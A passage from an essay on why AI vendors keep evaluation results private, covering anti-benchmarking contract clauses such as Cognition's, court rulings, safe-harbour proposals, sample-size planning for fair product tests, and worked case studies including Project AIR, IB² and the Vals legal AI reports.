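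**Frequent updates.** A vendor that changes its product every month may see little point in publishing a score that will soon be out of date, especially when other people go on quoting it, as they have with the 2024 error rates for legal research tools. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives this reason some theoretical support. It models sellers who hold exact observations of something that keeps changing, and who differ only in how old their observations are. If certification costs anything at all, only sellers with fresh observations certify them, and the rest stay silent. The paper isn't about AI products, but the model fits them closely, since a vendor has reason to pay to publicise last month's test but not last year's. But the vendor can solve much of the problem for free by putting a date and a version number next to the score.

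### Buyers who don't ask

All of the theory so far assumes that buyers notice silence and lower their offers. If they don't, a vendor with a bad result loses nothing by keeping it private. In the example with three invoice tools, buyers who treat a silent vendor as average will pay the vendor at 60 percent as if its tool were at 78. In Dye's setting, such buyers value a silent vendor at 50, so every tested vendor below 50 hides its result. This happens even when everyone knows that all the vendors have tested, which is when hiding should be impossible in theory.

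*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants held private information and chose whether to reveal it to others, who then acted on what they had or hadn't been told. The holders revealed good information and withheld bad. Those who withheld more expected the receivers to be more forgiving, and on average they were right about how receivers would act. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

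The result comes from a simple game, and professional buyers may be warier than the people who played it. But the point about feedback is worrying for AI purchases, because buyers may get very little practice at judging what it means when a company doesn't publish its results. A city might buy a permit-processing tool once in five years, and may never learn how the tools it rejected would have done.

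The GovAI interviews give some idea of what buyers do ask about. A finance specialist in a small city said, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works", and wanted to know how it would solve the problem. A good test result would answer that sensible question, but so would a confident sales story. Other officials did want technical detail, especially about training data. Both officials and vendors acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Agencies often relied on security and management certificates, but no equivalent certificate covers whether a chatbot gets its facts right.

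A vendor might then reasonably decide that a careful evaluation isn't worth the money. It would take 60 hours of clerks' time, and the customer might not read the resulting figure, which could also look worse than a rival's undocumented "90% response accuracy". A market can therefore end up without results even if no vendor conceals anything.

Limited attention also affects which results vendors publish. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's results, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the best ones. Suppose a vendor runs ten tests of a product, the scores average 80 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its brochure has room for three. The best three will average about 85. Milgrom's buyer isn't misled, because he knows there were ten tests and assumes the other seven scores were no higher than the lowest one he saw, but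 real buyers seldom know how many tests were run.

### Telling the reasons apart

A vendor's silence is strategic if it has a result and would have published a better one, and innocent if it would have stayed silent whatever the result. The vendor's stated reason can't settle which it is, because a vendor with something to hide can give any of the innocent reasons. Readers can learn more from what the vendor offers to do instead of publishing.

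| Stated reason | What a vendor with that reason should accept |
|---|---|
| Rivals would use the result | Showing the buyer the score in confidence, without the methods |
| The test data belong to customers | Publishing totals only, or running the product on the buyer's own cases |
| No agreed right answer exists | Letting the buyer's staff grade a sample of outputs |
| Testing costs too much | Letting someone else pay for a test and run it |
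| The product changes too often | Giving the latest result with its date and version |
| Nobody has tested the product | Saying so in writing |

A vendor's refusal is evidence that it is hiding something, but it isn't proof. A trial on the buyer's cases takes up the vendor's staff time as well as the buyer's, and a tiny company may turn down a small city for that reason alone. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues about a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the question was not a trap. That vendor's reticence elsewhere probably came from fear of how strangers would read the answer, which a private conversation can ease.

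Later events can expose a hidden result. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) points out that investors sometimes learn bad news about a company from other sources, and its managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. The managers must have had that information all along. Similarly, if an outside test scores a chatbot at 55 percent and the vendor replies the next day with an internal test from last spring that scored it at 70, buyers learn that the vendor already had a result last spring and chose not to publish it.

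An independent tester could check whether silence is related to results across the market by testing the products of silent and publishing vendors on the same cases. In the worked example with half of vendors tested, the publishers would average about 71 and the silent ones 41. If silence had nothing to do with results, both groups would average 50. A gap would not be conclusive, because careful companies may both build better products and test them more. The recall studies of medical devices had a similar problem.

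If vendors had to register each test before running it, as researchers do with clinical trials, an auditor could later compare the published results with the unpublished ones. Lower scores among the unpublished results would suggest strategic silence, while similar scores would suggest innocent reasons for not publishing. No such register exists for the products in the GovAI study, so we don't know how much of their vendors' silence is strategic.

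In the meantime, buyers can check whether the contract bars customers from testing the product and publishing what they find. A vendor's inability to afford its own tests would not explain such a ban.

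## Contract terms that stop customers and researchers from publishing tests

A company that has used an AI product for a year may know the product's error rate better than anyone except the vendor, but some contracts forbid customers from publishing what they measure. Lawyers call such a term an anti-benchmarking clause, or a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist whose tests provoked the first one.

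### How a database test changed software licences

By 1982 David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, had developed one of the first parallel database systems and wanted to see how well it worked. He and two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, wrote a set of tests called the Wisconsin Benchmark, ran it on several databases and published the results, which showed that Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt later told eWeek that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, telephoned his department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university kept him.

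According to *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* (Wheeler, 2017), Oracle changed its licence to bar users from publishing benchmark results that it hadn't approved. DeWitt recalled that "everybody soon inserted this clause", except for IBM. Both accounts come from opponents of the clause, though later licences show that it spread.

A contract gives a vendor more power over a critic than the law on harmful reviews does. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a dispute over a review of loudspeakers, the US Supreme Court required proof of "actual malice", meaning that the reviewer knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Wheeler points out that a DeWitt clause avoids this requirement because it rests on contract and copyright licensing. The vendor has to show only that the customer published the test, even if the test was accurate. Using software requires a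 licence, and the vendor is usually the only lawful source, whereas nobody had to accept a contract to use Bose's loudspeakers.

Most users accept the licence without negotiating or even reading it. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to the terms. It also cites a 2006 article that found that every court to consider the question had enforced terms accepted by clicking "I agree". In a business, one manager's acceptance can cover the whole staff, so an engineer who has never seen the contract can put the company in breach by posting a test result.

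### Stories out, numbers in

Cognition sells Devin, an AI agent that writes and repairs software. Clause 2.3(v) of Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), dated January 15, forbids business customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services".

"Performance information" covers much more than formal benchmarks. An engineer who blogs that Devin finished 12 of the team's 40 tasks has published performance information, and a favorable result, such as 38 of 40, would count too. The clause has no exception for accurate results, academic research, or tests that Cognition approves, although the nearby ban on using Devin to build competing products does allow for written approval. Cognition could still waive the clause for a particular customer.

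Customers may run tests for their own use. Clause 2.4 makes them responsible for evaluating whether the output suits their purpose, and Cognition disclaims any warranty in clause 8.2 that the product is accurate or error-free. Since clause 2.3(v) bans only making results public, a customer could perhaps show them privately to another company, although the contract's confidentiality terms might prevent this.

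Clause 3.4, on marketing, lets Cognition display the customer's name and logo. If Cognition asks for a written case study "detailing the collaboration and outcomes of the project" and the customer consents in writing, the customer takes part in it.

Suppose 30 companies with a contract like this measure how much time a coding agent saves them. Ten find an average saving of 30 percent, and the other 20 find no saving on average. The vendor can ask the ten for case studies, and the public will read about savings of 30 percent. The average across all 30 is 10 percent, but the contract bars the other 20 from publishing the results that would show this. Without the clause, a disappointed customer could publish its own figures to correct the impression.

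The contract doesn't show that Cognition chooses its case studies this way. Many customers wouldn't publish disappointing results even if they were allowed to, since the results might embarrass the people who bought the product.

Cognition revised the contract on June 8, 2026. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) keeps both clauses, but the penalty for publishing is milder. Under the January version, Cognition could terminate the contract of any customer that broke the use restrictions, which include the benchmark ban. The June version drops that right, so Cognition would have to rely on the general rule for material breaches to terminate a contract. That rule gives the customer 30 days to fix a breach that can be fixed. Cognition may still suspend access if it reasonably sees a risk of harm or liability to itself, including from "repeated or material violations" of the agreement.

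The ban did not cover customers who signed up for Devin through the website, because the agreement they accepted, Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025), had no such clause. A hobbyist could therefore publish a test, while a bank that had completed thousands of tasks with Devin could not. The terms also required Cognition to get a customer's consent before using its name, and to agree with the customer on what a case study would contain. Those terms may no longer apply. ConductAtlas' *Windsurf Terms of Service* (2026), a record from a service that tracks changes to online contracts, shows new Cognition Platform terms replacing those of Windsurf, a coding tool that Cognition had acquired, on July 1, 2026.

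In June 2026 Cognition also began offering enterprise customers its own measurement of the value of Devin's work. *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026) describes an AI agent that reviews each finished Devin session, judges whether the output was useful, and estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed. Cognition converts the hours to dollars at a standard rate. If the total is less than the customer paid over the year, Cognition issues usage credits of up to $10 million.

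Cognition has money at stake, which makes its claim more believable than a slogan, but it does the measuring itself. It validated the estimates by asking customers' engineers how long the tasks would have taken by hand. Wu argues that "the highs and lows average out" over many tasks. Random errors do, but if engineers typically overestimate by 30 percent, the average of a thousand answers will still be 30 percent too high. The developers in METR's 2025 trial made a shared error of this kind when they judged how much time AI had saved them. A Devin customer who timed the work properly and got a lower figure could use it to bargain with Cognition, but the enterprise terms would prohibit publishing it.

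### How common the clauses are

Some vendors prohibit testing altogether. Ho and colleagues describe an AI startup that invited a prominent law school to be among the first academic institutions to license its platform. The school had a standing AI committee and experts in AI governance on its faculty. The licence prohibited it from conducting any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests that it had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the vendor had used a standard form without much thought. A federal agency would have had rules to support its objection, but a small company that accepts the same form online may have nobody to negotiate with.

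An agreement from Windsurf contains the same ban as Cognition's, word for word. The *Terms of Service* of Luma, which sells AI video tools, also forbid users to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". The similar wording probably comes from shared templates, so the clause alone is poor evidence that a vendor has a bad result to hide.

The public terms of some AI companies do not explicitly ban publishing test results. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) compared eleven AI systems on office tasks and had to decide which companies they could safely name. On August 31 and September 7, 2026, they checked the public terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, the model marketplace OpenRouter and the companies that host the models they tested. One host expressly prohibited benchmarking. In the other terms, they found no explicit ban on publishing this kind of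 comparison.

The check covered only a few companies, most of which sell access to models rather than finished products such as invoice tools. Stenstrom and colleagues also note that a private order form can override the public terms, so a large customer may have accepted a ban on publishing tests that outsiders can't see.

Newman and Sawicki studied a much larger sample, the terms of 86 generative AI products, but they counted clauses on copyright, disputes and changes to the contract, not benchmark bans. They also left out four business products whose vendors rely heavily on private contracts. The share of AI products with a ban is therefore unknown, especially among the expensive business tools for which a published test would be most useful.

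### The vendors' case

Vendors have reasonable grounds for wanting some control over tests. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) gives two of their arguments: that reviewers who have to ask permission will get the latest version and its documentation, and that restrictions stop competitors from spreading misleading results.

Both arguments apply well to AI. Many products change every few months, and a tester can get a bad score by giving the product clumsy instructions. Tests by rivals are also a concern. Stenstrom and colleagues work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and built the test around its own systems before running it on other companies' products. They disclosed the conflict and left Iterate's products out of the ranking, but they gave none of the tested companies a chance to reply before publication.

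A ban on all publication also stops careful tests by people with nothing to sell. Some vendors use narrower wording. Network Associates, which made the McAfee antivirus software, replaced its ban with a notice after New York State challenged it. The notice asked testers to check with the company first that they had the right product and version, and warned that tests of old versions might not reflect current performance.

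Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers test its services and publish the results if they disclose "all information necessary to replicate" the test, according to ConductAtlas' *Benchmark Reciprocity Clause*. In return, AWS may test the customer's products and publish those results, even if the customer's own terms forbid it. The disclosure rule could be a problem for hospitals or law firms, because replicating their tests might require confidential records.

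| Contract | May the customer run a test? | May the customer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Law school licence, first draft | No | No |
| Cognition, enterprise terms | Yes | No |
| Network Associates, original wording | Yes | Only with the company's approval |
| Network Associates, later wording | Yes, after checking the version | Yes |
| AWS | Yes | Yes, with the details needed to repeat the test |

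Vendors may also adopt a ban because their competitors have one. If critics can publish one product's faults but not its rival's, the more open vendor looks worse even when its product is better. Wheeler, who wants the clauses outlawed, has some sympathy for companies in this position. A vendor that drops its ban alone may gain little.

### Whether a court would enforce a ban

The main American case is *People v. Network Associates*, which a New York trial court decided in January 2003. An online magazine had published a comparison of six firewalls, and Network Associates tried to suppress it. A rule on the company's disks and download page barred customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without its consent.

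The state's attorney general argued that the rule was an illegal restriction on consumers and the media. The judge, Marilyn Shafer, ruled against Network Associates on the narrower ground that the rule was deceptive. It appeared under the words "Other rules and regulations", which implied that it was backed by law. The company also said that its licence agreement was the entire agreement between the parties, but the licence agreement did not include the rule. Shafer banned the company from selling software with that wording and ordered it to count the sales it had already made, so that she could set a penalty. Network Associates promised to appeal.

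The ruling doesn't help Cognition's customers much. The ban in their contract is stated plainly in the body of the text, and nothing in its wording suggests that it is a government regulation. The attorney general's broader argument would have helped them, but the court did not adopt it.

The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 makes it illegal for certain standard contracts to restrict customers' reviews, including a "performance assessment". But the law covers only contracts "imposed on an individual" who had no meaningful chance to negotiate, as the software lawyer Kyle Mitchell explains in *Specifically Regulating Standardized Contracting*. He concludes that it does not apply to negotiated contracts, which include nearly all large business contracts, and that it may not cover sales between businesses at all. A freelancer who clicks through a vendor's standard terms may therefore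 have the right to publish a test, while a law firm with a negotiated licence for the same product probably does not.

A 2002 amendment to the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, an earlier model law for the states, made bans on lawful public discussion unenforceable against end users, but only where the vendor had made a copy of the software generally available "in its final form". By early 2003 only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the act, and critics worried that the amendment wouldn't protect magazine reviewers or customers with individually negotiated licences. An AI vendor today could also argue that the amendment doesn't apply to a product that runs on the vendor's own servers and changes every month, because no copy is released and the product has no final form.

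In 2025 Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley examined how a few well-known AI companies try to restrict what people do with their tools. According to Newman and Sawicki, Henderson and Lemley's article explains why such terms will fail as private regulation of powerful models. The article gives testers limited comfort, because whether a court would hold a business to its promise not to publish a test is a different question.

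A clause can also discourage publication without going to court. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that even legally void terms can deter people, which gives companies a reason to keep them in their contracts. A graduate student who gets a letter from a vendor's lawyers may well take test results offline, even with a good chance of winning the case.

### What happens to the research

Some researchers publish test results without naming the company involved. Stenstrom and colleagues published the score of a model run by the host with the ban, which they call "Provider P", but withheld the host's identity and raw output. The host can greatly affect the score. The same model had scored 26 and 62 out of 100 in earlier runs with two other hosts, partly because of technical limits that those hosts imposed. Stenstrom and colleagues name those two companies and report their low scores. They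 concede that the Provider P result is the only one in their ranking that no outsider could reproduce.

NIST, a government agency, published results in a similar form in 2018, when it compared programs that search software for faults. Its report lists the programs by name but gives the detailed results for "Tool A", "Tool B" and so on. Wheeler blames DeWitt clauses for this and calls the report useless to a developer who wants to choose a tool. The report can still show how good such programs are in general, or which faults they all tend to miss.

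Some tests are never published. FindLaw cites press reports of independent testers who gave in to vendors' threats, and of magazines that left products out of comparisons because the maker refused to supply a copy and then pointed to its benchmark clause. Wheeler says many researchers don't start tests they don't expect to be able to publish. This is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of studies that were never started.

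When customers and researchers need the vendor's consent to publish tests, the published results will tend to be favourable, because a vendor has little reason to approve unfavourable ones. A vendor can also pay for a flattering study, knowing that its customers need its consent to publish anything that contradicts it. Readers may then mistake several positive tests by different authors for independent confirmation.

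A ban on publishing tests harms research even when customers have no bad results to report, because it keeps researchers from combining small tests. Suppose 40 customers each check 50 of an invoice tool's decisions and find 45 correct. From its own test, each customer can conclude only that the tool's accuracy is probably between 79 and 96 percent. Together they have 1,800 correct decisions out of 2,000, which narrows the 95 percent Wilson interval to between 88.6 and 91.2 percent, provided that their invoices are similar enough to combine.

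Researchers also risk losing access to a model if their tests break the company's terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Davidson and colleagues judged that testing how easily users can get around a model's safeguards would break the rules, and that bans on deceptive uses could cover ordinary psychology experiments. OpenAI required its approval for national security uses, but they found no direct link for requesting it. These rules restrict what people do with a model and don't stop them from publishing its error rate. But a researcher who loses an account during a study can't finish it or repeat a test at a journal reviewer's request. The paper's conclusions are based on the terms alone, without interviews, so they don't show how often companies enforce these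 rules against researchers.

Researchers still publish independent tests of named products. The Stanford researchers who tested legal research tools named LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and METR named the coding tools in its trial. The clauses therefore explain only part of the shortage of public results, though they probably explain more of it for products that vendors sell only through business contracts.

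### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. For AI testers, it would bar a vendor from suing them or closing their accounts over research done in good faith.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that AI companies would attach to their terms. It would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight, and could borrow from existing academic licences for commercial software and datasets. The addendum would be quick to introduce because it needs no new law. But companies would have to agree to it, and those with the worst products have the least reason to do so. Requiring ethical oversight would also suit universities better than journalists or customers, who seldom have an ethics board.

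Wheeler wants a law modelled on the Consumer Review Fairness Act that would make DeWitt clauses illegal in business contracts too. It would bind unwilling vendors and protect customers as well as academics. But a law that only voided the clauses might leave much of their deterrent effect in place. Newman and Sawicki address the same problem in other one-sided AI terms, and suggest that lawmakers consider penalties for companies that use them.

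Neither proposal has yet changed the contracts described here. Cognition's June 2026 agreement has no exception for research, although Davidson and colleagues had proposed one five months earlier. In September, Stenstrom and colleagues were still reading each company's terms for themselves. They will not name Provider P without its written permission.

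## What an independent evaluation requires

Suppose a vendor tells an online furniture shop that its new customer-service assistant "resolves 90 percent of customer queries". The shop's current assistant seems to get about 85 percent of questions right, so the shop asks an outside tester whether the new one is better. The tester does most of the work before either assistant answers a question, because choices about wording, test cases and grading can easily change the result by more than the five-point gap between the two figures.

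### Writing the plan

The tester first turns the slogan into a statement that could prove false. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (such as whether a model does sums correctly), from a construct, which nobody can measure directly (such as intelligence). "Good customer service" is a construct. The shop and the tester agree on the criterion that the assistant correctly answers, without help from staff, at least 90 percent of the written English questions customers send about orders, deliveries, returns and refunds.

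"Correctly" is still too vague to grade. Hollek and colleagues address a similar problem with a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. Graders could interpret the requirement that it must not increase the risk of transmission in many ways, so they divide the requirement into statements that a grader can mark "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" for a single response. One is that the chatbot must ask about a person's vaccination status if that is unknown. Experts then weight each statement by how much harm failing it would cause. For the furniture shop, an answer might pass if it gives the right date or amount, applies the right policy, and promises nothing that the shop doesn't offer.

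Next, the tester should record the product's configuration, including the version, the underlying model and the company that hosts it, the written instructions, the documents the assistant can search, and whether it can issue refunds or only explain them. The vendor should be allowed to set up the product, since it could otherwise blame a bad score on the tester's settings. After that, nobody changes the setup until the test is over.

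The tester then draws questions at random from the messages customers send in the month after the freeze. The vendor can't have tuned the assistant on messages that didn't exist yet, and a random draw keeps the misspelled and confusing ones. Each question comes with a copy of the order records from the moment the message arrived, because the tester can't judge an answer to "Where is my sofa?" without them. Stored messages can't test how the assistant handles customers' replies to its answers, so evaluating long conversations also requires a live trial.

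Two of the shop's experienced employees work out the right answer to each question before they see any output, and a third settles disagreements. Graders then mark the responses without knowing which assistant wrote them. The tester should also report how often the first two employees agreed. If they agreed on only 88 percent of the questions, a one-point gap between two products would be very weak evidence that one is better.

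The metric is the share of all questions that the assistant answers correctly, with a separate count of mistakes that would cost a customer or the shop more than, say, $50. The baseline is the current assistant's score on the same questions. If the shop may replace staff rather than software, it needs the staff's score too.

### How many questions to ask

A tester can mistakenly report a difference that is due to chance, or miss a real one. By convention, testers limit the risk of the first error to 5 percent, counting false differences in either direction. They often accept a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference of the size they care about, which gives the test what statisticians call 80 percent power.

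If each product gets its own random sample of questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies, the number of questions per product is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For accuracies of 90 and 85 percent, the expression in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared gap is 0.0025. So n = 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 questions per product and 1,360 in total. With 50 questions per product, the tester would detect the difference only about 12 percent of the time.

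Giving both products the same questions usually reduces the number needed. Many questions are easy for both assistants and some are too hard for both, and neither kind helps to show which assistant is better. Only the questions that exactly one of them gets right do that. If d is the share of such questions, the formula becomes

n = 7.84 × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05².

If the two assistants' mistakes are unrelated, d is 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.22 and n is again about 680, but the staff have to work out only 680 right answers instead of 1,360. Assistants tend to get the same questions wrong, though, which lowers d. If d is 0.11, about 340 questions are enough. If the better assistant correctly answers every question that the other does, d is 0.05 and about 150 are enough. Pairing needs more than 680 questions only if the assistants tend to get different questions wrong, which is unusual.

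The tester doesn't know d in advance, so planning for the unfavourable case is sensible. The furniture shop's tester chooses 700 questions and gives all of them to both assistants.

### Registering, running and reporting

Before asking the first question, the tester deposits the test plan somewhere that dates it and prevents later edits. The plan includes the sample size, the main metric, the subgroups the tester will report, and how unanswered questions will be handled. Without it, a tester who dislikes the result can find a reason to drop some questions, and readers won't know.

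Suppose the test comes out like this:

| Outcome | New assistant | Current assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 609 | 581 |
| Wrong answer | 49 | 91 |
| Handed to staff | 28 | 21 |
| No answer, because of a technical fault | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 700 | 700 |

The new assistant answered 609 of 700 questions correctly, or 87.0 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 84.3 to 89.3. If the tester excludes the 42 questions that it handed over or didn't answer, the score becomes 609 of 658, or 92.6 percent, with an interval of 90.3 to 94.3. The vendor's 90 percent is above the first interval and below the second. Whether the claim holds depends on the denominator, so the plan has to specify it before the test. A handover can be the right response to a difficult case, but it counts against the assistant here because the restated claim was about questions answered without staff. Another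 shop might prefer a cautious assistant and could recalculate the score from the table.

The new assistant is still the better one. On 70 questions, only one of the two assistants was right, and on 49 of those it was the new one. Its lead is 4.0 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 6.3. The shop could reasonably buy it even though its advertised figure was too high.

The average also obscures the new assistant's weakness on refunds, where it got 84 of 120 questions right (70 percent, interval 61 to 77), compared with 525 of 580 on everything else (91 percent). The shop might use it for deliveries and leave refunds to staff. The tester named refunds in the plan, so this finding is more trustworthy than one found by searching the data. If the tester made 20 independent comparisons of subgroups that were really no different from the rest, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be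 64 percent.

### Repeating the test

The score applies only to the version the tester froze for the test. A new model, new instructions or a rewritten returns policy could change the assistant's accuracy, so the shop should repeat the full test after any major change. Between full tests, it could grade 100 fresh questions each month and investigate if fewer than 80 answers are correct. If the true accuracy is still 87 percent, this rule gives a false alarm in about 2 percent of months. If accuracy has fallen to 75 percent, the shop has about an 85 percent chance of detecting the drop in the first month.

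Old results can be badly wrong about current products. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), where the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that correctly concluded in 2025 that agents couldn't do freelance work would have been out of date thirteen months later, when the best score was more than 16 times as high.

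### Project AIR: rival products on the same X-rays

Project AIR, a Dutch research project, shows that outsiders can test competing commercial products on the same cases. The researchers collected X-rays from seven Dutch hospitals and used them to test programs that find lung nodules on chest X-rays and programs that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray.

The lung test included 386 patients, of whom 144 had at least one nodule, according to Diagnostic Imaging. A chest radiologist established the right answers from CT scans, which show nodules much more clearly than X-rays do. Seventeen human readers with varying experience read 140 of the X-rays as a baseline. The metric was the AUROC, which Epic also reported for its sepsis model.

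The readers averaged 0.81. Four of the seven products did better, and MedImaging reports scores of 0.93 for Lunit, 0.90 for Annalise.ai, 0.88 for Oxipit and 0.86 for Milvue. The researchers found no evidence that the products from Infervision, Siemens Healthineers and Vuno performed differently from the readers.

The two bone-age programs had typical errors of 0.63 and 0.57 years, compared with 0.68 for the human readers. Both programs' errors were slightly smaller, but again the difference was not demonstrable. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* nevertheless opens by reporting that these programs "fell short". A hospital that wants to save radiologists' time may be happy with software that only matches their accuracy.

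Oxipit, one of the vendors, confirms on its website that vendors had no control over the data. Vendors could decline to take part, however, and the researchers tested only nine of the 17 eligible products. If vendors with weaker products were more likely to decline, the results overstate the performance of the market as a whole, but they are still good evidence about the nine products tested.

More than a third of the patients in the lung test had a nodule, so at a hospital where nodules are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false. A newer comparison of software from seven manufacturers is closer to ordinary conditions. Hall (2026) reports that it covered 5,235 patients, 1.4 percent of whom had a visible lung cancer, and that sensitivity ranged from 20.8 to 77.8 percent. These percentages are consistent with finding 15 and 56 of 72 cancers. Even with so few cancers, the 95 percent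 intervals (13 to 32 percent and 67 to 86 percent) are far apart. Sensitivity alone doesn't determine which product is best, but a hospital that assumed the products were roughly equivalent could buy one that misses many more cancers than another.

### IB²: one model, several providers

Any company can download and run an open model, so several providers may sell access to the same one. The IB² protocol, which Stenstrom and colleagues designed to test AI on office work, treats each combination of model, provider and settings as a separate system. Its 128 tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, charts, databases and software tools, and a program grades the answers with 987 checks.

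Stenstrom and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B on all 128 tasks through three providers.

| Provider | Score out of 100 | What a separate check of the provider found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 26.12 | It accepted at most four images per request, but the test required up to 13 |
| CoreWeave | 62.25 | It cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (fragments of text), despite advertising a limit of 262,144 |
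| "Provider P" | 68.27 | It passed all ten requirements |

A buyer who knew only the model's name could not have predicted these limits. The size of the gaps is less certain, since each provider had only one run. A different set of office tasks, with fewer images and shorter answers, might have shown almost no gap. Stenstrom and colleagues admit that they completed their list of ten requirements after the DeepInfra and CoreWeave runs, so they can't claim that a check planned in advance found those two failures.

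A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 77.38 in one setup and 82.54 in another. The interval for the difference runs from 0.11 to 10.60 points. The setups differed in several ways, including the version of the testing software, so the provider may not have caused the gap.

IB² has useful rules for handling failures. A system that returns nothing usable gets zero for that task. The procedure that decides whether to retry a failed request has no access to the correct answer or the score, so it can't favour a system by retrying only its wrong answers. A successful retry doesn't replace the original score. Under these rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave no valid response on 11 tasks, came fifth of eleven systems, but it comes first if those failures are left out.

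Strict scoring rules can also be unfair. A system built from two GLM models lost points for 23 responses that contained the required data in the correct format but surrounded it with ordinary sentences. A company with software that can extract the data could have used those responses. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore suggest that such a company treat the system's low scores on those tasks as a minimum.

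The top two systems scored 88.34 and 87.37, and the interval for the difference between them includes zero. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Stenstrom and colleagues decline to rank the top nine systems against one another.

Iterate.ai, the AI vendor that employs the researchers, paid for the study, wrote the tasks and the answers, and keeps them secret. This conflict of interest affects some findings more than others. Iterate could have chosen tasks that suit certain models, perhaps without meaning to, which would distort the comparison between models more than the comparison of one model across three providers. However, the conclusion that a model's name isn't enough suits Iterate because it sells complete systems.

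All the model usage for the published results cost $245.99. Writing and checking the tasks must have cost far more, but a vendor that already has a good test set can't easily claim that running it is too expensive.

### The Vals reports: vendors that can withdraw

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has published two comparisons of legal AI products. For the first, the *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025, law firms supplied more than 500 questions with reference answers, covering seven kinds of task. A group of lawyers did the same work without generative AI and without knowing it was a test. Vals AI graded the answers with an AI model because grading by hand would have taken more than 400 hours.

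Thomson Reuters entered its assistant CoCounsel for four tasks, and Harvey entered for six. The table gives the percentage scores on the four tasks both attempted.

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Harvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| Building a chronology | 80.2 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
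| Average | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.6 |

Thomson Reuters advertises these results on its website, describing CoCounsel's scores as "each exceeding the Lawyer Baseline by more than 10 points". That is true of the average and of two tasks. On data extraction the lead was 2.1 points, and on chronologies CoCounsel scored below the lawyers. Thomson Reuters also writes that CoCounsel's average of 79.5 percent was the highest of any vendor. Harvey averaged 77.5 percent over its six tasks, but its average was higher than CoCounsel's on the four tasks that both companies entered. Vendors can still make inaccurate claims about an outside test, but readers can catch them by checking the results.

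Margins of error also need careful interpretation. Vals AI gives CoCounsel's data extraction score as 73.2 ± 3.1, based on 204 individual checks. For that many checks, 3.1 points is one standard error, so a 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide. CoCounsel's 2.1-point lead over the lawyers could therefore easily be due to chance.

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, came out in October 2025. It tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions that no vendor had seen. This time people did the grading. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing where it came from, and a third checked every score of zero. The four products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, while the lawyers who answered the same questions scored 69 percent. ChatGPT scored 80 percent on accuracy, the same as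 the specialist products' average, but the specialist products did better at citing sources.

Both studies let vendors withdraw before publication, and some did.

| Vendor | First report, February 2025 | Legal research report, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Took part in four tasks | Did not enter |
| LexisNexis | Withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report | Did not enter |
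| vLex | Took part in five tasks, withdrew from one | Agreed to take part, then withdrew |
| Harvey | Took part in six tasks, withdrew from one | Not among the published participants |
| Vecflow | Took part in five tasks | Not among the published participants |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, OpenAI | Not among the published participants | Took part |

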